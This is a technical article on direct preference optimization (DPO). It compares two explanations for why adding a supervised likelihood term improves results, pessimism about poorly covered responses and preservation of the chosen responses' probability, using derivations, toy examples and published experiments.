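# How to test why a supervised likelihood term improves direct preference optimization: pessimism or likelihood preservation

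## DPO, its added likelihood term and the two explanations

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually apply it late in training, once a model can already follow instructions, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Many also add a supervised term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses, and the combination often gives a better model than DPO alone. One explanation is that the term makes the model pessimistic about responses for which the data provide little information. The other is that the term corrects a side effect of DPO, which tends to lower the probability of the preferred responses. Both explanations fit the usual results, and no published experiment seems to have been designed to distinguish them.

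### The DPO loss

Each item of training data consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, of which a person or another model has marked one as better. The better one is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the labels come from, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

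$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

The older route from comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Under that penalty, the best possible model multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt,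 so the extra quantity cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big], \qquad h_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the data. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty in the original problem, and a large value keeps the model close to the reference. The implicit reward of a response is $h = \beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. We write $h_w$ for the implicit reward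 of the chosen response and $h_l$ for that of the rejected one.

The two implicit rewards enter the loss only through their difference, so the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training halves the chosen probability to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one to 0.001, the log-ratios become −0.69 and −4.61, their difference is 3.91, and the loss drops to 0.517. Responses outside the pair now hold about 80% of the probability, up from 50%.

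Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, mapped the loss from the same starting probabilities and found it was lowest wherever the rejected response's probability was close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. They also confirmed in experiments that when both responses lose probability, it moves to responses absent from the data.

### The added term

The combined loss is

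$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{anchor}} \mid x)\big],$$

where the anchor responses $y_{\text{anchor}}$ are the ones whose probability the term raises, nearly always the chosen responses, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back plain DPO. Papers call the addition the SFT term, after supervised fine-tuning, or the NLL term, after negative log-likelihood.

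The added likelihood term can have a large effect. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat on pairs of worked solutions to grade-school math problems, where the chosen solution ended in the right answer and the rejected one in a wrong answer. One round of DPO with the term reached 73.1% on the GSM8K test, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Supervised training on the chosen solutions before plain DPO did not produce the same gain, reaching 60.3%.

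Published weights for the likelihood term are hard to compare because the formulas differ. Pang and colleagues divide the log-probability by the length of the response, whereas Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the whole log-probability in their derivation. For a 200-token response, a weight of 1 in the first form equals a $\lambda$ of 0.005 in the second. This difference affects Cho and colleagues' concern that the likelihood term can outweigh DPO. DPO's upward pull on the chosen log-probability never exceeds $\beta$ and fades as the model learns to separate the pair, while the likelihood term's pull stays constant. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the likelihood term's pull is therefore at least ten times as strong as DPO's, and at $\lambda = 10$ Cho and colleagues' loss map favored policies far from the reference model. The arithmetic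 holds for a term on the whole log-probability. With length normalization, a weight of 1 gives a pull of only 0.005 on a 200-token response, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training.

### Pessimism and likelihood preservation

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit as pessimism. A finite set of comparisons determines the rewards of some responses fairly well but leaves the rewards of others uncertain. A reward fitted to such data, whether by a separate model or implicitly by DPO, will be too high for some of the uncertain responses, and training then pushes the model toward them. This leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps improving while the true reward stalls or falls. To prevent this, they judge each candidate model by an unfavorable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, so that a response needs support in the data to count as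 good. The practical loss they derive from this worst-case problem is the DPO loss plus the likelihood term.

The idea of support in the data has a precise form, which is coverage. Write $\Delta_r$ for the gap that a candidate reward function $r$ assigns between two responses to a prompt, and $\Delta^\star$ for the true gap. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ (a policy being a model seen as a distribution over responses) is, with zero as a floor,

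$$C(\pi) = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta^\star - \Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta^\star - \Delta_r)^2\big]}}.$$

The numerator compares responses from $\pi$ with responses from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which supplies the anchor responses. The denominator is the error on the pairs in the data. Coverage is good when $C$ is small. When $C$ is large, some reward function could be nearly right on every labelled pair and still give $\pi$'s responses rewards that are far too low.

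More researchers favor the likelihood-preservation explanation, and it has a more practical origin. Pang and colleagues plotted the log-probability of the chosen solutions during training. It fell under plain DPO and rose with the term, which they suggest may help explain the better accuracy. Meta's developers, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used a weight of 0.2 and reported that the term kept the desired formatting and prevented the fall in chosen log-probability. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) frames the idea as minimizing the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of chosen responses above some minimum. Converting this constraint into a penalty in the standard way gives the combined loss, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty for going below the minimum. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called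 the fall "likelihood displacement" and traced it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

### An example with three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a toy problem adapted from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The problem has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. Response c is the worst of the three, but it was never compared with the others.

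| | a | b | c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| A DPO solution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since the reference model gives a and b equal probability, its terms cancel and the DPO loss reduces to $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. This reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi(b) = 0$, for any positive $\pi(a)$. Response c does not appear in the loss, so half the probability can end up on c without increasing the loss, and the trained model is then worse than the one it started from. With $-\lambda \log \pi(a)$ added, both parts of the loss are at their minimum together only when $\pi(a) = 1$, so for any positive $\lambda$ only the last row minimizes the total loss.

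According to the pessimism explanation, the term helps by correcting an error on c. The implicit reward of c in the DPO solution is $\beta \log(0.5/0.1)$, about $1.6\beta$, while that of a is only about $0.1\beta$, so the trained model in effect ranks c first without any comparison to support it. According to the likelihood preservation explanation, the term helps by raising the probability of a to 1. Plain DPO does nothing to keep the probability of a high, and in the version by Xu and colleagues, one possible solution assigns 0.1 to a and 0.9 to c. But once b has zero probability, $\pi(c) = 1 - \pi(a)$, so raising a and removing c are the same change.

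One detail in the table fits poorly with the preservation account. In the DPO solution shown, the probability of a has risen slightly, from 0.45 to 0.5, so there is no displacement to repair under the definition of Razin and colleagues. A floor that only kept a at its starting value would still allow c a probability of 0.55. The likelihood term removes c because it keeps pushing a well above that starting value.

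The example also depends on c being bad. If c had a true reward of 2, the DPO solution would be worth 1.5 and the likelihood term would discard the best response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses its own three-response example, in which the unseen response should keep its starting probability of 0.3. Its method penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two responses in the pair, so that the unseen response neither gains nor loses probability. A likelihood term on the preferred response would drive the unseen response's probability to zero.

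### Why the loss cannot settle the matter

Knowing the loss function tells us how a model is updated, but not which of the many effects of those updates improves it. Two teams that used the same loss, data, anchor responses and random seed would get the same model even if they disagreed about why the loss works. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the anchor responses always lowers the probability of other responses, including some of uncertain quality.

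Researchers also use the same evidence to support both explanations. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in chosen log-probability to overoptimization, in which the model drifts toward responses with spuriously high reward and so away from the chosen ones. Their plots show that the term largely prevents the fall, which they take as support for pessimism. Pang and colleagues use much the same kind of plot to support likelihood preservation. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, cites both Liu and colleagues and Razin and colleagues for the same term.

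So the most common experiment, training with and without the term and comparing scores, cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A test has to change something that matters to only one of them. An experimenter can alter the data so that coverage improves while chosen responses still lose probability, apply the term to responses other than the chosen ones, or hold the chosen probability fixed by some other method before adding the term.

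### What turns on the answer

Researchers still use the likelihood term. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop siding automatically with users who describe personal conflicts. They used Pang and colleagues' loss and found that it outperformed plain DPO.

The likelihood term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports worse performance after adding it to training in which the model generated fresh responses every round. The term did preserve likelihood, since at one point in the third round the log-probability of chosen responses was −126 with it and −166 without it. Pang and colleagues also trained in rounds, but the term improved their results. If the term helps through pessimism, a developer who keeps collecting comparisons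 on the model's own responses should need it less and less, whereas if it helps by preserving likelihood, the need lasts for as long as chosen responses lose probability to worse ones.

The answer also affects which responses to use as anchors. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a small model that grades other models' answers, describes applying the term only to chosen responses, to avoid making poor ones more likely. On the preservation account, chosen responses are the only sensible target. The theory of Liu and colleagues requires only that the anchor responses come from a distribution that the data cover. They mention the initial model's own responses as an option.

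The most important question is whether the likelihood term protects against errors in the learned reward. If the pessimism explanation is right, it does, and developers with sparse comparisons have a reason to use it. If the preservation explanation is right, the term only keeps the probability of preferred responses from falling, and other methods may do that better. Razin and colleagues found that discarding pairs with similar responses raised a model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts more than adding the term did.

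Yuan's results are a reason not to rely on the chosen likelihood alone. With a weight of 0.5 on the likelihood term, the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed almost flat throughout training, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Accuracy at extracting details from financial filings barely changed. The preference data included neither task. Yuan did not train a model without the term for comparison, so the drop may come from the term, from DPO or from both.

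## What the pessimism explanation predicts

The pessimism explanation rests on Liu and colleagues' derivation of the combined loss from their worst-case problem. Each step involves something an experimenter could vary, such as the weight of the supervised term or the choice of anchor responses.

### From a worst-case reward to a likelihood term

In symbols, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that scores best against its own worst plausible reward function:

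$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, which is large for a reward function that fits the comparisons badly. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ has the same role as in RLHF. The positive number $\eta$ sets the trade-off between fitting the comparisons and giving the policy a low score. Assigning low rewards to the responses a policy favors worsens the fit if labelers often compared those responses, but does not affect the fit if they never did. A policy that relies on untested responses therefore gets a poor score.

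The formula subtracts the reward of a fixed baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward. Without the subtraction, the minimization could lower every policy's score by lowering all the rewards for a prompt equally, which would not worsen the fit to the comparisons. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels any such shift.

As it stands the problem is impractical, because each candidate policy needs its own worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum, which is legitimate under conditions discussed below. For a given reward function $r$, the best policy is then the RLHF solution on which DPO rests:

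$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward of this policy, net of the KL penalty, is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is a minimization over reward functions alone:

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Big\}.$$

The last step is the substitution behind DPO itself, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. It turns the fit to the data into the DPO loss. In the square brackets, $\log Z_r$ cancels and leaves $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model is fixed, so its part does not affect the solution, and the result is

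$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the combined loss with $\lambda=\eta\beta$, and the anchor responses are samples from the baseline policy.

The quantity in square brackets is how much the best policy under $r$ appears to beat the baseline, after the KL penalty. It equals the negative of the average implicit reward of the anchor responses. So when the anchors become unlikely, the model's policy appears far better than the baseline under its own implicit reward, and the likelihood term penalizes this apparent advantage.

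The three-response example shows the effect on policies that give b zero probability, which the DPO loss does not distinguish. With a as the anchor, the apparent improvement over always answering a is $1.50\beta$ for the policy that puts 0.9 on c and $-0.11\beta$ for the one that puts 0.5 on c. It is $-0.80\beta$ for the policy that always answers a, because moving away from the reference model is penalized. Adding the likelihood term selects the policy with the lowest value, which always answers a and so gives c zero probability.

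### The choice of baseline

In this account the anchor responses are a reference point for measuring reward. The theory requires only that the data cover them, not that they be good. Chosen and rejected responses both meet this requirement. Each pair contributes one of each, so neither distribution can be more than twice as dense anywhere as the distribution of all responses in the data. The reference model's own responses are less certain to meet it. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often train small models on responses written by larger proprietary ones. Their example is UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. They consider the need for a well-covered baseline a weakness of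 the theory. This objection is weaker when the anchors are the chosen responses, because the term needs only samples from the baseline and the dataset already contains them.

The three-response example can be solved exactly for different anchors. The table uses $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, with the same reference model as before.

| Anchor responses | a | b | c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
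| a (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b (rejected) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Samples from the reference model | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| c (never compared) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even the rejected response, b, works as an anchor. Raising the probabilities of a and b by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged and makes b more likely, so c has zero probability at the minimum. Anchoring on samples from the reference model keeps c at its starting probability of 0.1. Anchoring on c, which the data do not cover, gives the worst possible policy. The probability of a also rises in the first three rows, so the example illustrates the theory but does not rule out likelihood preservation.

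### The assumptions and where neural networks depart from them

The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is one of the candidate reward functions, with values between 0 and some maximum $R$. Swapping the maximum and the minimum also requires the set of candidates to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and suitably convex. Convexity here means that for any two reward functions in the set and any mixing proportion, the set contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the two objectives, for every policy. Rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features satisfy this condition because an average of two such rewards is also linear in those features.

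Language models do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of any single network of the same size. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that without convexity, DPO with a likelihood term can lose its guarantee. In the version they analyze, the anchors come from the reference model, which also generated the data, so poor coverage of the anchors does not explain the failure. They conclude that the term is not enough to prevent overoptimization and propose a different change to the DPO loss. Their result shows that failures exist, but not that they are common in practice. A benefit seen in a large model therefore does not follow from the theorem behind the pessimism explanation, even if that theorem describes the right mechanism.

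The theorem also describes the exact minimizer of the loss, but developers stop training before reaching it. Liu and colleagues trained for one or two passes over the data. Stopping early can leave the model far from that minimizer. In the three-response example with a as the anchor, the exact minimizer is the same for every positive $\lambda$, but a short run with a tiny $\lambda$ would end up almost where plain DPO does.

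### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that solves the worst-case problem, and $N$ the number of labeled pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}.$$

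$C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward functions and with the confidence required. The result holds when $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt N$. The solution falls short of another policy by at most an amount that grows with the square of that policy's coverage coefficient and shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many pairs halve the bound.

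If the data cover some good policy well, a pessimistic method will find one nearly as good, even if the data reveal little about other responses. Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee. Methods without pessimism typically have an all-policy guarantee, which depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this is true of DPO for a simplified class of models. They measure coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, assuming that the reference model generated the data. A higher value means worse coverage. With the reference model of the three-response example, the value is 2.2 for always answering a and 10 for always answering c. A pessimistic method's guarantee of doing nearly as well as always answering a would depend only on the 2.2.

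Before $\eta$ and $\beta$ take their final values, the bound in the proof has the form

$$\frac{C(\pi)^2\,\eta}{8\kappa^2}+\frac{3\,\iota^2}{\eta N}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}.$$

The part proportional to $\eta$ is the loss from caution, which penalizes good responses with thin support along with bad ones. The part with $\eta N$ in the denominator is the error from relying on noisy data, and more pairs reduce it. Minimizing their sum gives $\eta=2\sqrt6\,\kappa\,\iota/(C(\pi)\sqrt N)$. Liu and colleagues use this value with $C(\pi)$ set to 1, presumably because nobody knows the true coefficient in advance. The best weight is smaller when the data cover the good policy poorly, so sparse data do not automatically call for a larger likelihood term.

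The upper bound limits how large the gap can be but doesn't predict its size, and it is very loose. If rewards range from 0 to 5, a dataset has 60,000 pairs, and we generously assume that $C(\pi)=1$, $\iota=1$ and the KL part is zero, the bound is about 112, although the gap cannot exceed 5. Bringing the bound down to 5 would take about 30 million pairs. Plain DPO's weaker guarantee also doesn't mean that it does worse on a given dataset. An experiment can instead test how the likelihood term's benefit and best weight change with $N$ and with coverage, if we assume that real performance follows the same pattern as the bound.

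### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached the same loss at about the same time by a different route. Their method, VPO, starts with the fitting of a reward function and adds a penalty:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\;\big\{\ell(r)+\alpha\,J^\star(r)\big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, summed over the pairs, and $J^\star(r)$ is the highest KL-penalized reward any policy could obtain if $r$ were the true reward. A reward function that wrongly gives some unseen response a very high score has a large $J^\star$, because a policy could exploit the error. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, the penalty favors the one with the smallest $J^\star$.

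Arbitrary shifts in reward are a problem here as well. Cen and colleagues solve it by requiring the average reward under a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero. With the closed-form policy, $J^\star(r)$ then equals $-\beta$ times the average log-ratio of trained to reference probability on the calibration policy's responses, which is again the likelihood term. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) restates the method by subtracting the calibration policy's reward from the value, just as Liu and colleagues do with their baseline. In that form the two derivations are nearly the same, with the calibration policy serving as the baseline policy.

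Cen and colleagues also connect VPO to a more traditional kind of pessimism, which takes the set of reward functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one and judges each policy by the one that gives it the lowest value. They show that VPO solves a problem of this type, but $\alpha$ implicitly determines the size of the set, so nobody has to choose it.

Their guarantee, for linear rewards, also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Besides the coverage of the best policy, it depends on how far the trained policy is from the calibration policy in directions that the data cover poorly. The theorem uses $\alpha=\sqrt N$, which looks at first like the opposite of Liu and colleagues' advice, since it grows with the amount of data. But VPO sums the preference loss over the pairs, and the likelihood part is an average. Dividing the whole loss by $N$ gives

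$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{N}=\frac{\sqrt N\,\beta}{N}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N},$$

so on an averaged loss the weight falls as $1/\sqrt N$ in both papers. With $\beta=0.1$ and 60,000 pairs, $\lambda$ would be about 0.0004, although the theory is much too loose for the constant to mean anything. Anyone who compares weights from different codebases needs to check first whether the preference loss is a sum or an average.

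### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the loss by retraining two public chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma. They trained Zephyr-beta on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and Zephyr-gemma on a mixture of about 7,000 pairs, using the chosen responses as anchors. They picked $\eta=0.005$ for both models by comparing results on held-out data, and otherwise gave DPO and the combined loss the same settings.

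To compare the trained models directly, they had the models answer 200 held-out prompts and used GPT-4 to judge which answer was better. Discarding unusable verdicts left 150. They also ran two public benchmarks judged by GPT-4: MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's on 805 questions. The length-controlled AlpacaEval figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

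| | Reference model | DPO | DPO with the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-beta: direct comparison | | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Zephyr-beta: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Zephyr-beta: MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Zephyr-gemma: direct comparison | | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Zephyr-gemma: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| Zephyr-gemma: MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

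Every comparison favors the term, but the margins are small. The standard error of a 56% win rate on 150 judgments is $\sqrt{0.56\times0.44/150}$, or about 4 percentage points. That puts the 56% about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and the 54% for Zephyr-gemma about one. GPT-4 could declare a tie, which would make the true error slightly smaller. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr-beta's 2.1-point lead is about one standard error if the two models' scores are independent. They answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably lower. Most of the improvement over the reference model comes from DPO alone.

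The term also kept the log-probability of chosen responses higher for both models, but this would happen under either explanation because the term directly raises that log-probability.

A further test on math and coding problems used a likelihood term divided by response length, with a weight of 0.2. Accuracy on GSM8K was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference model. Scores on the harder ARC science questions and the standard version of a Python benchmark barely changed. Dividing by length gives short responses more influence than they have in the derivation, so the GSM8K gain is weaker evidence for the theory than a gain of that size would otherwise be.

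Anyone who repeats the main experiment should check how the code weights the likelihood term. The weight in the derived loss is $\eta\beta$. At $\eta=0.005$, the term's gradient with respect to a chosen response's log-probability is initially one hundredth of DPO's, and it becomes larger than DPO's only once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by about 5.3. The published settings also list "eta" values of 0.01 and 0.05, which are probably values of $\beta$. If the code applied 0.005 directly with $\beta=0.01$, the term would be a hundred times stronger and its gradient would equal DPO's at the start of training.

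Liu and colleagues did not vary the factors that matter to the pessimism explanation. They kept coverage and the number of pairs fixed for a given model, and used only chosen responses as anchors. They collected no new labels during training, and they report one value of $\eta$ and one random seed. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward, so they could not directly check whether the implicit reward had overrated any responses.

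### Four predictions

The predictions below depend on how the bounds scale, not on their constants. Two of them, the freedom to choose anchors and the change of sign, come directly from the two theories. The other two are inferences from the mathematics.

1. The benefit of the likelihood term grows as coverage shrinks. More exactly, it should grow as the data reveal less about the responses that plain DPO might drift toward, provided that they still cover some good policy. If the good policy loses coverage as well, the guarantee weakens and the theory no longer predicts a larger benefit. At the other extreme, when the comparisons determine the reward of every response the model is likely to produce, pessimism has nothing to correct. The term should then add almost nothing, even if chosen responses still lose probability under plain DPO.

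2. At fixed $\beta$, the best $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. Four times as many pairs should halve it. A weight that stays constant would keep the price of caution constant too, while the noise it guards against fades. If $\beta$ also follows the theorem and falls as $1/\sqrt N$, then $\lambda$ should fall as $1/N$, so an experiment has to hold $\beta$ still. The Zephyr results offer no support here. The dataset for Zephyr-beta was more than eight times as large as the one for Zephyr-gemma, which implies a value of $\eta$ about a third as large, yet the same 0.005 came out best for both. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the models and the number of passes over the data also differed and the other values tried are unknown.

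3. Any anchor responses that the data cover can serve. Chosen responses should have no special status, and a suitably small weight on rejected responses should also help. Responses from outside the data should help less or do harm. The prediction concerns whether the term works at all. Some covered anchors may still work better than others, as they do in the three-response example.

4. The sign of the term reverses when the model gathers new labels. With a fixed dataset, an overrated response stays overrated. When labelers keep judging fresh responses, the model soon produces the overrated one and the new label corrects the error, whereas an underrated response may never get a trial. Cen and colleagues therefore reverse the penalty on $J^\star(r)$ for online training, so that the loss lowers the likelihood of the calibration policy's responses and encourages exploration. A positive term should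 lose its advantage in this setting, and a small negative one should help. How much it helps is less certain. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that DPO on the model's own fresh responses improves coverage with each update even without an exploration term, if the batches are large enough. The theory is otherwise on firmer ground here than with fixed data, since Huang and colleagues note that a guarantee for the online version with the reversed sign does not need the convexity that language models lack.

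## What the likelihood-preservation explanation predicts

The likelihood-preservation explanation starts from the observation that DPO often makes chosen responses less likely, so its predictions depend on why that happens and when it does harm. No theorem derives the combined loss from this explanation.

### A model in which the chosen probability cannot fall

Suppose a model stores a separate number, or logit, for each response and converts the logits $s_i$ into probabilities by $\pi(i)=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. If the data contain a single pair, a gradient step on the DPO loss raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount and leaves the others alone. For a small step size $\varepsilon$, the chosen log-probability changes by

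$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\varepsilon k\,\big(1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big),\qquad k=\beta\,\sigma(h_l-h_w).$$

The factor $k$ measures how strongly DPO updates the model on the pair. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. Both $k$ and the bracket are positive, so the chosen response always becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a slightly more realistic model, in which the representation of the prompt stays fixed and only the final layer learns.

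In the three-response example, plain DPO that starts from the reference model moves a model with separate logits toward always answering a. Once training has raised the logit of a by 3 and lowered that of b by 3, a has a probability of 0.987 and c only 0.011. The solutions that put half or more of the probability on c minimize the DPO loss, but gradient descent on separate logits never approaches them because the probability of c never rises during training.

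When a prompt has several pairs, a chosen response can lose probability even here. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a rule for this case, ignoring the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. When a prompt has only one pair, the chosen response wins every time, so the step raises its probability.

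### Why similar responses fall together

A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so a push on one response moves others. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to those parameters. On a single pair, DPO changes the chosen log-probability at the rate

$$k\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big).$$

The chosen response loses probability when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, because pushing the rejected response down then lowers the chosen response's probability more than the direct upward push raises it.

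Razin and colleagues worked out when this happens in a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden embedding with the token's own vector, its unembedding. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings. It also changes the unembeddings, which contributes the positive amount found in the model with separate logits, multiplied by the squared length of the hidden embedding.

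A made-up example shows how moving the hidden embedding can lower the chosen token's probability. Let the unembeddings be (3, 1) for the chosen token "No", (3, 0) for the rejected token "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (0, 1), because they have the same first coordinate, which carries their shared meaning. Moving the hidden embedding one unit in this direction raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If these are the only three tokens, the step lowers the probability of "No" whenever "Yes" is more likely than "Never". In the real models that Razin and colleagues examined, the part of the difference vector at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the part along it.

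For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2=\tfrac12\big(\|H_l\|^2-\|H_w\|^2-\|H_w-H_l\|^2\big).$$

The first expression is the definition, and the second follows by algebra. A pair scores high if the two sums are close together or if the rejected response has the larger sum, which usually means the rejected response is longer. The exact formula for the change in log-probability weights each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one because about 69% of them were positive on average.

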